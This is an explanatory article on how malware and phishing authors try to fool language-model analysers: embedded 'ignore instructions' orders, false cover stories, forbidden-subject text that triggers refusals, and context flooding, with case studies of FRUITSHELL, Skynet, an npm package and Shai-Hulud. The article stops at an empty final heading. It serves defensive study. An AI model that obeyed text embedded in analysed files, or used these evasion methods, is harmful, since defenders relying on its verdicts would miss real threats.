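# Adversarial manipulation of language-model-based malware and phishing analysis

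## How language models are used to judge files, emails and web pages

Adversarial manipulation of language-model-based malware and phishing analysis means preparing a malicious file, email or web page so that a large language model asked to judge it answers wrongly or not at all. Malware is software written to harm whoever runs it. Phishing is a message or web page that poses as something trustworthy to obtain passwords, money or access. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. This ability also lets it summarise code, answer questions about a document or label an email as dangerous.

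Security teams adopted these models largely because human analysts can examine only a small share of the material, and software has to sort the rest. VirusTotal, a Google service to which people upload suspicious files, receives more than two million samples a day. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) reports that even in large operations, human analysts had taken apart fewer than 1 percent of new files.

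### Two kinds of detector

Feature-based detectors, the older kind, apply signatures, rules or a trained classifier to measured properties of an item. A signature identifies something already known to be bad, either by a hash, which is a short value computed from the whole file that changes if a single byte changes, or by a characteristic run of bytes. A rule combines conditions, for instance that a program installs itself to run at startup and contains a blocklisted web address. A classifier is a statistical model that engineers train on many items labelled harmful or harmless. For compiled programs, *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual inputs as file headers, imported functions, strings, sections, digital signatures, behavioural indicators and entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look. The classifier turns these measurements into a score, and the detector raises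 an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

A sentence inside a file claiming that the file is harmless may slightly shift one of the measurements used by a feature-based detector, but the detector cannot follow instructions. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) summarises other problems with feature-based detection of malicious software packages. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, cannot follow code that a program assembles only as it runs. Dynamic analysis, which runs the program in a closed environment, is resource-intensive and can miss a payload that waits before acting.

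A language-model analyser uses a large language model to read a file, email or web page, or data extracted from it, and give a security verdict or an explanation. The model can connect scattered clues and describe in plain words what a program seems to do. Its input also includes text that the attacker wrote.

### One program, from upload to verdict

On 18 October 2025, VirusTotal received a macOS program that none of its antivirus engines flagged. Code Insight, VirusTotal's language-model analyser, identified it as malware.

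A compiled program is machine code, and a full translation into readable form is often too long for a model and too slow to produce at scale. According to Quintero and colleagues, Code Insight therefore first uses a tool to extract the points where execution starts, the functions the program imports from the operating system or offers to other programs, the relevant strings (readable text such as file names and web addresses) and summaries of selected functions. Choi and colleagues use a similar "evidence builder" for Windows and Linux programs, which also collects metadata about the file and its sections. Much of the extracted material is text that the malware's author can choose freely. For example, changing a product name or adding an unused string does not alter what the program does.

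Next, software assembles the prompt, which is the text the model receives. It contains the operator's instructions, such as the task and the permitted labels, and the extracted evidence. Choi and colleagues supply the evidence as JSON, a common format of named fields. The prompt has to fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in word fragments called tokens. Code Insight makes a single call to Google's Gemini model, whose window holds a million tokens. For the October test, VirusTotal withheld outside metadata and earlier antivirus results, so the model could use only the program itself as evidence.

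According to the explanation returned for the macOS program, the program fetched a second script from a remote server, saved it and ran it. It then turned off the check on the server's certificate and sent back a file of local data. An analyst who reverse-engineered the program by hand confirmed every detail. Three antivirus engines flagged the program nine days later, and eleven had flagged it by 28 October.

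The analysers that Choi and colleagues tested return a label (benign, suspicious, malicious or unknown), a short account of the reasoning and a confidence value between 0 and 1. The confidence value deserves some caution because the model generates it as text, like the rest of the answer, and it may not match any internal measure of uncertainty.

Products differ in how they act on the model's verdict. According to Microsoft's documentation, the Security Alert Triage Agent in Defender, its security suite, resolves an alert itself if it judges it to be a false alarm, but leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the threat real. The agent can therefore close the case on a real threat by mistake, whereas a false alarm that it judges real takes up an analyst's time. Marking a malicious file as suspicious can also delay its review, because analysts tend to work through a queue in order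 of severity.

Emails and web pages go through much the same stages, but the evidence differs. For an email, it is typically the sender's details, subject, body and links. For a web page, it is the address, source code and sometimes a screenshot.

### Where such analysers stand in 2026

Code Insight began in early 2023 with short PowerShell scripts and grew to cover office documents, PDFs, software packages and, by late 2025, compiled Apple programs. The October trial covered 9,981 programs that were new to VirusTotal. Code Insight flagged 164 of them, and more than 70 antivirus engines together flagged 67. Thirty of the antivirus detections were errors by Microsoft's engine, which Microsoft later corrected. Code Insight also made errors, such as labelling a harmless component of a programming tool malicious, and many of its extra detections were adware, licence-key generators or game cheats.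 The trial provides useful examples, but it can't be used to calculate a detection rate because nobody established the true status of all 9,981 files.

In February 2026 the service also began analysing "skills", small packages of instructions and scripts that extend the AI agent OpenClaw, and it had soon analysed more than 3,000 of them with Gemini 3 Flash. In April VirusTotal described two experimental community plugins that pass its verdicts straight to AI agents. One can quarantine files, and the other "fails open" by default, meaning the agent carries on working if VirusTotal is unreachable. In June VirusTotal's *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026) announced that an outside company's analyser would also give verdicts on extensions for the code editor Visual Studio Code.

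According to Microsoft's documentation, the file analysis in Security Copilot shows an assessment of a file with its certificates, strings and system calls. Microsoft tells users to always review the results, and it was still recommending the feature to security teams in 2026. Microsoft also has an agent that uses a language model to assess emails that employees report as phishing. This is the same triage agent that closes false alarms. Its email function is generally available, while its extension to cloud and identity alerts remains in preview.

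Microsoft's Project Ire decompiles programs and records the evidence behind each conclusion. *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reported two tests in August 2025. On Windows drivers, recall (the share of malicious files that the system caught) was 0.83, and precision (the share of its malicious verdicts that were right) was 0.98. On nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools could not classify, precision was 0.89 but recall was only 0.26. Microsoft planned to add the prototype to Defender as Binary Analyzer.

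Language models are also used to scan the code packages that programmers download from public registries such as the Python Package Index (PyPI), where attackers upload harmful packages. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with several styles of prompt. The models caught most malicious packages, but in 51 percent of the configurations, more than half of the flagged packages were safe or nearly so (precision below 0.5). The detection test used 103 files, ten of them malicious, so the scores of individual models are rough. Ryan and colleagues recommend using the models for initial triage before human review.

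Toda and Mori got much better results by dividing the work among a group of models with tools. In their system, CHASE, a supervising model plans the analysis, a second model decodes hidden code and a third investigates web addresses. For one package, the supervisor had an encoded command decoded, found a download link in it, revised its plan and sent the link to be checked. The check showed that seven security vendors had already flagged the link. On 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless packages, CHASE caught 98.4 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.08 percent of the harmless ones. It took a median of 4.5 minutes per package.

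Human analysts also work directly with assistants that can use tools. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described OpenAI's o3 model connected to the disassembler IDA Pro, and noted that some comparable set-ups let the model run commands on the analyst's machine. By September 2026, such assistants were common enough to have a cheat sheet, Zeltser's *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips* (2026). It covers assistants that operate decompilers and debuggers, and advises running them in an isolated lab because the sample may contain text meant to hijack them. Google Threat Intelligence's *Release Notes* for April and May 2026 list new decoding and file-format functions for its agentic tool. G DATA's *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026) criticizes researchers who paste scrambled code into a chatbot and treat the output as fact.

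### Why the attacker's text can steer the model

All these systems feed untrusted text to a model whose output depends on that text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem to an older flaw. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the field as a command. David C argues that language models allow no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no built-in separation between instructions and data.

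A recruiter might ask a language model to score CVs. A candidate can hide a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. This is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker places text in material that a model will read, written so that the model treats it as an instruction or as trusted information. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system. A malware author can likewise plant text in a file without access to the analyser, and can be fairly sure that the analyser will extract strings from the file.

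Developers label the parts of a prompt with tags for the operator, the user and tool output, and they train models to give each part its proper authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models represent these labels internally. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise each passage's tag from the model's internal activity. When text sounded like a user's message but carried the tag for tool output, the classifier still identified it mainly as a user's message. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest.

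*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary. An analyser with good labels will resist many attacks, though its operator has no guarantee that it will resist all of them.

### Four ways to mislead an analyser

An attacker can give the model orders or try to persuade it. An order might tell the model to report that the file is clean. Persuasion relies on a cover story, false text that explains the item's suspicious traits as normal. Choi and colleagues, for example, made malware present itself as a security product, which would have legitimate reasons to watch the screen and the keyboard. A cover story can deceive even a model that follows its operator's instructions exactly, because the model treats the false text as evidence.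 Perfectly separating instructions from data would therefore not solve the problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general point that adversarial data can corrupt an agent's work even when the agent follows no outside instruction.

An attacker can hide or reword the evidence without including any message to the model. Obfuscation rewrites code to make it harder to understand without changing its behavior, and a paraphrase attack rewords a phishing message without changing its request. Attackers obfuscated code long before language models existed. Ryan and colleagues asked models to name the harmful traits in malicious packages that nobody had altered for the experiment, and the models missed about 70 percent of the instances of obfuscation by encoding.

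Refusal is a weakness only of models with guardrails, which are safety mechanisms, in the model or around it, that block or refuse certain content. Developers may train the model to decline dangerous requests, or place a separate filter on its input and output. Guardrails can obstruct malware analysis because legitimate analysts also submit harmful code and ask how it works. Zeltser advises analysts whose assistant stops on safety grounds to try again, narrow the request or join the provider's programme for researchers. An attacker can provoke a refusal with a refusal trigger, which is text on a forbidden subject placed in the malicious item so that a guardrail stops the analysis.

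Finally, the attacker can exhaust the analyser or break its output. Context flooding fills an item with so much text that the model cannot read, or does not reach, the malicious part. Other items might push an analysis past its time limit (CHASE stops after 20 minutes) or lead the model to answer in a form that the surrounding software cannot process. These failures also happen without an attacker. In the trait-naming task, Ryan and colleagues could use only 50,892 of 73,150 responses because of timeouts, formatting problems and execution errors. The danger is that the system may treat a missing result as a sign that the item is safe. Zeltser warns analysts to check that an assistant has not reported that a tool found nothing when it actually failed or timed out.

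### How studies count success

The attack success rate is the share of attacked items on which the attacker achieves what a study counts as success. Studies define success differently, and the choice of definition can double the rate.

In an invented example, a team tests an analyser on 50 malicious files and 200 harmless ones. The analyser correctly labels 40 of the malicious files and wrongly flags 6 of the harmless ones, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless items wrongly flagged, is 3 percent. The team then adds misleading text to the 40 malicious files the analyser caught. The analyser now labels 20 of them malicious, 6 suspicious and 10 benign, and refuses to answer on the other 4.

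| What counts as success | Files out of 40 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Benign verdict | 10 | 25% |
| Benign verdict or refusal | 14 | 35% |
| Benign or suspicious verdict | 16 | 40% |
| Benign or suspicious verdict, or refusal | 20 | 50% |

A benign flip is a change from malicious to benign. A downgrade is any change from malicious to a less severe verdict, including suspicious or unknown. Choi and colleagues report both, as "strict" and "soft" success rates. They count an "unknown" verdict as an abstention and rank it between benign and suspicious, reasoning that it prompts no immediate action from an analyst. A refusal resembles an abstention but may leave no verdict to record, so researchers have to decide how to count it. In the example, counting the four refusals as successes adds ten percentage points to either measure, while dropping those files gives 10 out of 36, or 28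 percent. The sensible choice depends on how the surrounding system handles unanswered files. If it sends them to a person, the attacker gains a delay, but if it lets them through, a refusal has the same effect as a benign verdict.

The ten files that the analyser missed before the attack are excluded, because the attack did not cause those errors. Choi and colleagues likewise kept only the 35 of 50 Windows samples that Gemini 2.5 Pro had labelled malicious before the attack. They used the same 35 to test two other models, so a file that one of those models would have labelled only suspicious without the attack still counts as a downgrade for that model.

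A low attack success rate means little without the false positive rate, since an analyser that labelled everything malicious would have an attack success rate of zero. When harmful items are rare, small differences in the false positive rate also greatly change the number of false alarms per harmful item. Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI holds about 73 harmless packages for every malicious one. At that ratio, a false positive rate of 3 percent produces more than two false alarms for each malicious package. The 0.08 percent rate that Toda and Mori measured would produce about one false alarm for every seventeen malicious packages.

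### What a sample, a replay and an experiment can show

Evidence about these attacks comes from malware in circulation, replay tests and controlled experiments. A sample found in the wild with text aimed at a model shows that somebody intended to interfere with automated analysis, or was at least trying out the idea, but it does not show that the text worked. Such samples may also be unrepresentative, because defenders are less likely to notice an attack that succeeds completely.

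A replay test runs a sample with embedded text through chosen models to see whether the text affects their output. Check Point Research did this with the Skynet sample, whose embedded instruction failed on both OpenAI models it tried. The result is only known to hold for those model versions, that prompt and that way of presenting the code. A commercial analyser might filter out the text before passing the code to its model, or might use a weaker model that follows the instruction.

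Controlled experiments compare the same items with and without the attack, so researchers can attribute a changed verdict to the added text. The results depend on the conditions the researchers set. Choi and colleagues used 50 Windows and 40 Linux samples, allowed one query per file and built their own evidence builder. They acknowledge that the outcome might change if the builder suppressed self-justifying strings or supplied verified facts about a file's origin. Companies also update closed models without notice, so a later team may be unable to reproduce the figures. These experiments don't measure how many attackers use a technique, which requires counting samples in circulation.

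## Malware that tells the analyser it is harmless

An attacker can try to mislead a language-model analyser by including text in a file that tells the analyser to stop or that the file is safe. Researchers reported three such programs in 2025. FRUITSHELL dates from January and Skynet from June. Researchers reported the text in the third, a package named eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, in December, but its author may have written it before either of the others. The dates matter because Check Point and some of the press presented Skynet as the first malware to try this.

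### FRUITSHELL

FRUITSHELL is a reverse shell, a program that connects from the victim's computer to the attacker's and runs whatever commands come back. It is a short script in PowerShell, the command language built into Windows, and its variables are named after fruits. In a comment near the top, the malware's author tells language models that they need not analyse the file because it is not malicious and only generates prime numbers from 1 to 1,000. The script contains no code for generating primes, as Fetterman (2026) points out in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, an article for Cisco's threat-research group Talos.

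The script began as a demonstration. By 28 January 2025, Tihanyi had published it in *PSSW100AVB*, an online collection of scripts for penetration testers (people who attack a system with its owner's permission). No antivirus vendor flagged it on that date. Tihanyi also compared the script with and without the comment. AI-based tools flagged the version without the comment, but VirusTotal's "Crowdsourced AI" section, which shows verdicts from language-model analysers, treated the version with it as legitimate.

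That is the only reported success for any of the three programs against a working security service. The evidence is weak because Tihanyi describes a single script, doesn't name the model behind the verdict, and gives no sign of having repeated the test, though a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Still, the two versions of the script differed only in the comment, and the verdict changed in the way the comment's author wanted, so the result is better evidence than a guess about what such a comment might do.

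Other people then used the script. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in November 2025, lists FRUITSHELL among five malware families with new AI features and marks it "observed in operations". The other four use a language model for some of their work, such as writing commands or searching for passwords. FRUITSHELL is the only one whose AI-related text targets defenders. Google does not identify victims, date the operations or say whether the comment helped.

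Over the 15 months after the script first appeared on VirusTotal, Fetterman found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four separate actors. None of the nine is a variant of FRUITSHELL, so the actors copied the comment but not the program. The nine range from simple scripts to ROZESHELL, a more advanced collection. Each copy keeps the claim about prime numbers, regardless of what the script does. This looks more like imitation than careful testing, though an actor who had tested the comment and found that it worked would also have had no reason to change it.

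### Skynet

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded an unfinished Windows program to VirusTotal. Strings inside it suggest its author named it Skynet. Check Point Research noted that an older botnet, known since at least 2012, had the same name, but found the new program far more rudimentary.

Skynet quits unless it is running from the expected temporary folder. It then looks for signs of a virtual machine, a simulated computer in which analysts run malware safely, by checking details such as the names of disks and running processes. It tries to read the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers, and starts a concealed copy of Tor, which routes internet traffic anonymously. But the program prints the data it collects instead of sending it to anyone, and it prepares resources that it never uses. Check Point Research thought Skynet was an isolated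 component, a test run or a proof of concept.

The program contains a string in which its author orders a language model to forget all earlier instructions, act as a calculator on the next code sample, and reply with a phrase announcing that it has found no malware. According to The Stack, the variable that holds the string has an obscene name directed at AI.

The order is also badly designed. Its author requests the "no malware" phrase as a sign that the model has understood, so a model that followed the order would be confirming its new role as a calculator without judging the file. A person skimming the output might still mistake the phrase for a verdict, but software that expects one of a few fixed labels, like the analysers that Choi and colleagues tested, might reject it as malformed.

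Check Point Research tested the sample on OpenAI's o3, after making sure the model had no access it could use to do harm. The model continued its analysis and didn't output the phrase. The same test on GPT-4.1 had a similar result. Check Point's *AI Evasion* adds that the company's analysis system labelled the file malicious, with the comment that "the binary attempts a prompt injection attack." This may well be a second description of the o3 test, so it is safer not to count it as a third model.

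Journalists at The Stack got a different result when they gave consumer chatbots the string without the program around it. ChatGPT 4o and Perplexity's Sonar both replied with the requested phrase, while Anthropic's Claude declined to act as a calculator. The two tests measure different things. In The Stack's test, the order came from the user, whose orders a chatbot is meant to follow. Only Check Point's test involved indirect prompt injection, because the user had asked for an analysis and the order was inside the material being analysed. The Stack also reports that the string consistently failed in "higher-end production environments with rudimentary checking", but does not name them.

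### The package eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2

npm is the main public registry of packages for the programming language JavaScript. One widely used package there, eslint-plugin-unicorn, adds rules to ESLint, a tool that checks code for mistakes. According to The Hacker News, a user called "hamburgerisland" uploaded an imitation named eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 in February 2024.

The security company Koi, which drew attention to the package's embedded text, found that the imitation contains no ESLint rules, only a description copied from the real package. When a programmer installs the imitation, a script automatically collects the computer's environment variables and sends them to an address at Pipedream, a legitimate automation service. Environment variables are settings that programs read at startup, and developers often keep passwords and access keys in them.

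Version 1.2.1 also contains a variable named "prompt", which nothing else in the package refers to. In its text, the author asks the reader to forget everything it knows, then claims that the code is legitimate and had been tested in an internal sandbox. Koi says it doesn't know whether the text ever fooled a security tool, and it reports no replay test on outside models. Koi's own scanner, which it trains to look for attempts to manipulate AI tools, flagged the package because of the text. Koi sells that scanner and presents the case as an advertisement for it.

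OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious open-source packages, had listed the package as malicious long before. Its entry, *MAL-2024-1019* (2024), dates from 20 February 2024 and rests on a finding by Package Analysis, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, that version 1.1.6 communicated with a domain associated with malicious activity. This is good evidence that the package was stealing data or preparing to do so in February 2024. The entry doesn't mention any text for language models, so it provides no evidence that the package's author was already writing to AI scanners.

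The original entry also covered only version 1.1.6, although Koi traced the malicious code back to 1.1.3. *MAL-2024-1019* (2024), an older copy kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, still lists only that version. A tool that looked up version 1.2.1 by its exact number would have found nothing. The OSV entry didn't cover all versions until a GitHub advisory extended it on 2 December 2025. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 package, versions* (2025), an entry added to a commercial database the same day, does mention the text for AI scanners. It quotes the tidied wording used by The Hacker News rather than the wording in the code, so Snyk probably didn't check the package independently.

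The package stayed on npm for nearly two years, and The Hacker News counted 18,988 downloads. Judging by Koi's timeline, it seems to have lasted because npm took no action even on the version that the database had named, and nobody extended the warning to later versions, rather than because of the embedded text. The download count covers every version, including those without any known message to a model. npm has since removed the package, and Snyk's *eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2@0.0.1-security vulnerabilities* shows a "security holding package", a harmless placeholder, under its name.

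Neither Koi nor the databases give a publication date for version 1.2.1. Koi places it after the detection of 1.1.6 on 20 February 2024, and Snyk described its text on 2 December 2025, which leaves a window of more than 21 months. The version numbers don't narrow this window, because an author can publish several versions in a day. If the first upload was in February 2024, this author reached 1.1.6 within twenty days, so 1.2.1 could have followed that same month or more than a year later. npm records when each version is published, so the registry's records could probably settle the date.

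### Was Skynet the first?

Check Point wrote that Skynet "appears to be the first documented instance" of malware built to manipulate an AI detector. TechRadar's *This new malware has developed a spooky way to tell AI-based detection* opens less carefully, with "For the first time ever".

FRUITSHELL was on GitHub more than four months before Skynet reached VirusTotal, and Tihanyi had described the comment and its apparent effect next to the script. Check Point's claim can hold only if FRUITSHELL doesn't count as malware. There is some case for excluding it, because Tihanyi offered it to penetration testers, and Google's report that attackers were using it came out more than four months after Check Point's article and gives no date for the attacks.

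But the case for counting Skynet as malware in use is no stronger than the case for FRUITSHELL. Check Point Research reported no victims, described Skynet as half-complete and could only speculate about its author's motives, which might have included curiosity. A definition that excludes FRUITSHELL because no attack with it is known from before June 2025 would also exclude Skynet. If the author's purpose is the test instead, Skynet looks more malicious, because it tries to copy SSH keys, while FRUITSHELL was published for testers. Even so, the two work alike on a victim's machine, where a reverse shell runs the commands of whoever controls it. Talos calls FRUITSHELL the first malware of this type.

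Nobody doubts that the npm package is malicious, and it may predate both programs. It is the earliest of the three if its author published version 1.2.1 before 28 January 2025, which is consistent with the published dates but unproven. The February 2024 database entry doesn't show when version 1.2.1 was published, because it concerns a different version and a suspicious domain.

FRUITSHELL is therefore the earliest of the three with a firm date, while Skynet was the first of them that a security company publicly analysed and tested. Someone may have tried the same thing earlier without being noticed, which is more likely if the text never reached a scanner trained to look for it.

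### Why the orders failed

Nobody has examined what happens inside o3 or GPT-4.1 while processing Skynet, so any explanation of why the attack failed on them is partly inference. It probably failed largely because of its wording. Skynet's text included an order to ignore all previous instructions, the best-known form of prompt injection, and The Stack compared the text to techniques already old by 2025. Developers train their models against such phrases, and Choi and colleagues point to benchmark results in which leading models increasingly refuse them. Eli Smadja, a research manager at Check Point, called Skynet "naive" in an article preserved by the AI Incident Database.

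The setting also made the attack harder. An analyst had asked the model to explain a program, and the attacker's order was a string inside that program. A model that distinguishes the analyst's request from the program's contents can treat the order as one more thing to explain. The order also looks suspicious, because developers of ordinary software have no reason to tell a malware analyst what to conclude. Check Point's system reported it as an attack.

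An order of this kind also neither removes the other evidence nor gives an innocent reason for it. In Skynet's code, o3 could still find the checks for virtual machines and the hidden copy of Tor. Choi and colleagues isolated this weakness in tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where override text changed none of 35 malicious verdicts to benign, while a cover story changed 30.

FRUITSHELL's comment and the npm text each combine an instruction to disregard something with a false statement about the code. Neither statement explains what the code visibly does. Generating prime numbers doesn't require a connection to a remote computer, and testing in a sandbox doesn't explain why a code-checking plugin collects passwords. A model that reads the rest of the file can detect the mismatch. If Tihanyi's comparison is right, an analyser on VirusTotal missed it in January 2025, even though the script is only a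 few dozen lines long.

Check Point Research did not report repeating its test on either model, and better-written text may work better even on strong models. In Talos's later test runs, the most effective techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour about 35 percent of the time.

### What such text costs the attacker

The text is very easy to add and doesn't stop the malware from working. PowerShell skips comments, so FRUITSHELL behaves the same with or without its comment. A compiler normally discards comments when it turns source code into a Windows program, so in malware like Skynet the text has to go in a string instead. Adding a string is hardly more work, and neither the string nor the unused variable in the npm package interferes with what the malware does.

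Older ways of evading analysis take more work than adding a sentence. An author who encrypts or scrambles a program has to make sure that it still unpacks itself and runs correctly on other people's computers, and may have to repeat the work once detectors can recognise the method. Someone who adds a sentence doesn't need to test the program again or know whether an analyser will ever read the file. Copying the sentence into another program takes seconds and no understanding of language models, which probably explains how a single comment could spread to scripts by unrelated authors. Because an attempt takes so little effort, even a small chance of success can make it seem worthwhile.

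Fetterman (2026) argues in *Introducing CAIRN* that text meant to mislead a model must always be in plain text so that the model can read it, which means defenders can always detect it. Talos uses this in CAIRN, a toolkit for finding malware that uses or targets AI. CAIRN searches data already extracted from files, such as their strings and the behaviour recorded when they ran, without downloading or running the files again. One of its up to 24 search filters looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems. Further rules then check for other signs of malicious use, since a harmless program that works with language models may also contain prompts.

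A plain search of a file can miss these messages, because the text only has to be readable by the time it reaches the model. Skynet's author encrypted most of the program's strings, and an assistant that decodes hidden strings as part of its work, as one of the models in CHASE does, could itself uncover an instruction that the search had missed. A search also finds only the kinds of wording that somebody thought to look for, so collections built this way will tend to overrepresent blunt and copied messages.

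Copied messages, however, are trivial to search for. The prime-number comment is the same string in FRUITSHELL and in the nine scripts that borrowed it, so an ordinary signature can match it. A feature-based detector, which does not follow instructions in the files it scans, can flag all ten files by the comment that was meant to help them avoid detection.

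## Malware that makes the analyser refuse, stall or run out of room

The three programs from 2025 carried text meant to win a clean verdict. In several samples found in 2026, attackers tried to stop the analyser from giving any verdict. They added text on subjects that models refuse to discuss, filler to use up the model's context window, or fake error messages to make the analysis look broken. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, written for the software-security company JFrog, Cohen (2026) describes the new aim as "no verdict".

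Making a model refuse to analyse code can be easier than changing its verdict. Skynet's author tried to get o3 to disregard the suspicious code, and failed. An attacker who wants a refusal only needs to include enough material on a forbidden subject to trigger a guardrail. However, a refusal helps the attacker only if the software around the model mishandles it, and an outsider usually can't see that software.

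### How a refusal becomes a missed detection

Suppose a company scans every new npm package before its programmers can install it. The scanner sends a model an instruction to look for malware, followed by the package's code. One package's code begins with a long comment about weapons. A guardrail detects the forbidden subject and stops the answer, so the scanner receives a short apology or an error code. The scanner doesn't find a "malicious" label in the reply, so it records no findings for the package. The company blocks only packages with findings, so its programmers can install this one.

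No step in this chain produced a verdict that the package was safe. The error lies in the software that treats a missing verdict as a clean one, much as the fail-open VirusTotal plugin does during an outage.

Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) compares this failure with the older one, in which injected text produces a false clean verdict, and points out that the malicious package passes review either way. A false clean verdict looks like any other clean verdict in the logs, but an operator who records refusals can count them and recheck the files.

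If the guardrail is a separate filter, as Cohen describes it, the model may have recognised the malware before the filter removed its answer. If the model refuses because of its own training, it may not have produced any analysis. A scanner that receives only the refusal can't distinguish between these cases.

The position of the trigger matters for some analysers. According to Cohen, a guardrail that checks the whole input will react to the trigger wherever it is, so an attacker could also put it at the end. But an agent that reads a file in portions may stop after the first one. If it does, and the trigger fills that portion, the agent will have read no code and will have no partial findings to report.

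### The Shai-Hulud files of June 2026

Shai-Hulud is a worm, meaning malware that spreads by itself, and it appeared on npm in September 2025. It steals passwords and access keys from programmers, and its early versions used them to publish infected copies of all the packages a victim maintained. Zscaler attributes the early waves to a group called TeamPCP with high confidence. It is less certain about anything after 12 May 2026, when the group published the worm's source code for anyone to use, so it is unclear who added the text about weapons.

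Security companies use the names of the 2026 waves inconsistently. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, Miasma is the payload that attackers put into Red Hat's packages after compromising an employee's GitHub account. The name comes from a description the malware adds to the GitHub repositories it creates. Hades got its name in the same way when the worm spread through PyPI in June. Zscaler also uses Miasma for a wave in March and Hades for one in May, so two reports about "Hades" may concern different attacks.

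On 8 June, attackers published malicious versions of six Python packages for genetics and related research within a minute. *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026), an analysis for the security company Endor Labs, describes how they work. When a programmer's code loads one of the packages, a compiled component runs a JavaScript file of about 5.4 million bytes. Lines 1 to 99 of that file are a comment about biological and nuclear weapons, and all the executable code is on line 101. The comment has no effect on what the malware steals, but an agent that opened only the first hundred lines would see only the comment.

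Socket, which scans open-source packages, thought the attackers probably wanted a model to refuse the analysis, according to SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*. Its researchers, quoted in Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), also mention other possible effects: confusion, a context polluted with irrelevant material, and a classification made before the model reaches the malware. Raj favours an explanation other than refusal and calls the comment padding, aimed at tools that summarise or classify a file from its opening lines.

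The file's size makes Raj's reading plausible. Even at a generous four bytes per token, 5.4 million bytes is about 1.3 million tokens, more than the million-token window of the Gemini model behind Code Insight. Many analysers would have to work from an extract, and the beginning of the file is an obvious choice. The comment could then fill the extract and leave no room for the code, even if no guardrail reacted to it.

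StepSecurity, a company that protects automated build systems, reports that the opening text instead told the analyser to ignore the code below and describe the package as verified and clean, and Zscaler repeats this. Different packages may have carried different text, though StepSecurity's list includes the version of the package ensmallen that Raj examined. The comment may also have contained both texts, since Raj prints only part of it and Socket found fake system instructions alongside the forbidden material. The text about weapons is better supported, because Socket, Endor Labs and JFrog all describe it and Raj reproduces some of the wording. If StepSecurity is also right, the attackers were trying to get a clean verdict as well as a refusal.

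Shai-Hulud may have contained refusal triggers before June. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, mentions that leaked code from the worm contained a string meant to stop Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, from analysing it. If this is the code that TeamPCP published in May, the worm used such triggers at least a few weeks before the Hades wave. Zscaler lists no evasion of language-model scanners in any wave before 8 June, but it may have overlooked a single string.

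None of these companies reports that a scanner passed an infected package because its model refused to analyse it. Endor Labs had all six of Raj's packages quarantined within 30 minutes, and Socket noted that pattern matching and behavioural rules still worked on the files. But Raj found that stolen credentials began to arrive in the attackers' GitHub account about 20 minutes after publication, so even a refusal that only sends a package to the back of a human analyst's queue could help the attacker.

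### JFrog's replay test

JFrog's own sample was an npm package that supposedly contained only type definitions, which help programming tools check code and don't need to run anything during installation. But a script in the package ran on installation and unpacked a large block of scrambled code. Text made to resemble classified documents about weapon systems appeared above that code.

Cohen gave this file to several models in the ways people normally use them: through chatbots, an API (which lets other software call a model), the Claude Code agent, and Ollama, which runs models on one's own computer.

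| Model | Access route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Every route tested, including Claude Code | Blocked |
| Gemini | API | Blocked |
| Gemini | Chatbot | Found the malware |
| ChatGPT and DeepSeek | Every route tested | Found the malware and the planted text |
| Qwen | Run locally | Found the malware and the planted text |

The two Gemini results are the most useful for anyone who runs a scanner. Automated scanners normally call a model through an API, so an engineer who tried the sample in Gemini's chatbot and saw a correct answer would have wrongly expected a scanner to get it right too. The result doesn't establish how Google's own Code Insight would respond, because Code Insight sends its model extracted evidence and Google may configure the guardrails differently for it.

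Cohen also watched some of the blocked answers as they appeared on screen. The models had begun to describe the suspicious code, and even the planted text, when the guardrail replaced the answer with a refusal. This is good evidence that those models could recognise the malware. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily have helped, since the guardrail would have replaced its answer too.

Cohen concludes from the pattern of results that the outcome depended on whether a guardrail ran before the analysis, not on which model was smarter. Cohen seems right that the smarter model didn't matter. The claim about guardrails is harder to establish from outside, because a product can have a guardrail that this particular text didn't trigger. ChatGPT might well refuse a file with a different forbidden subject or a more convincing imitation of a request.

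The test covers only one file. Cohen does not give the model versions or the number of attempts, and expects the results to change as companies adjust their guardrails. The evidence that this file's text works is nonetheless stronger than the evidence the 2025 replays provided for Skynet, because the text had the effect its author probably wanted on two major providers' models. A study that counted only benign verdicts as successes would still record every Claude result as a failed attack.

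### GuardBreaker

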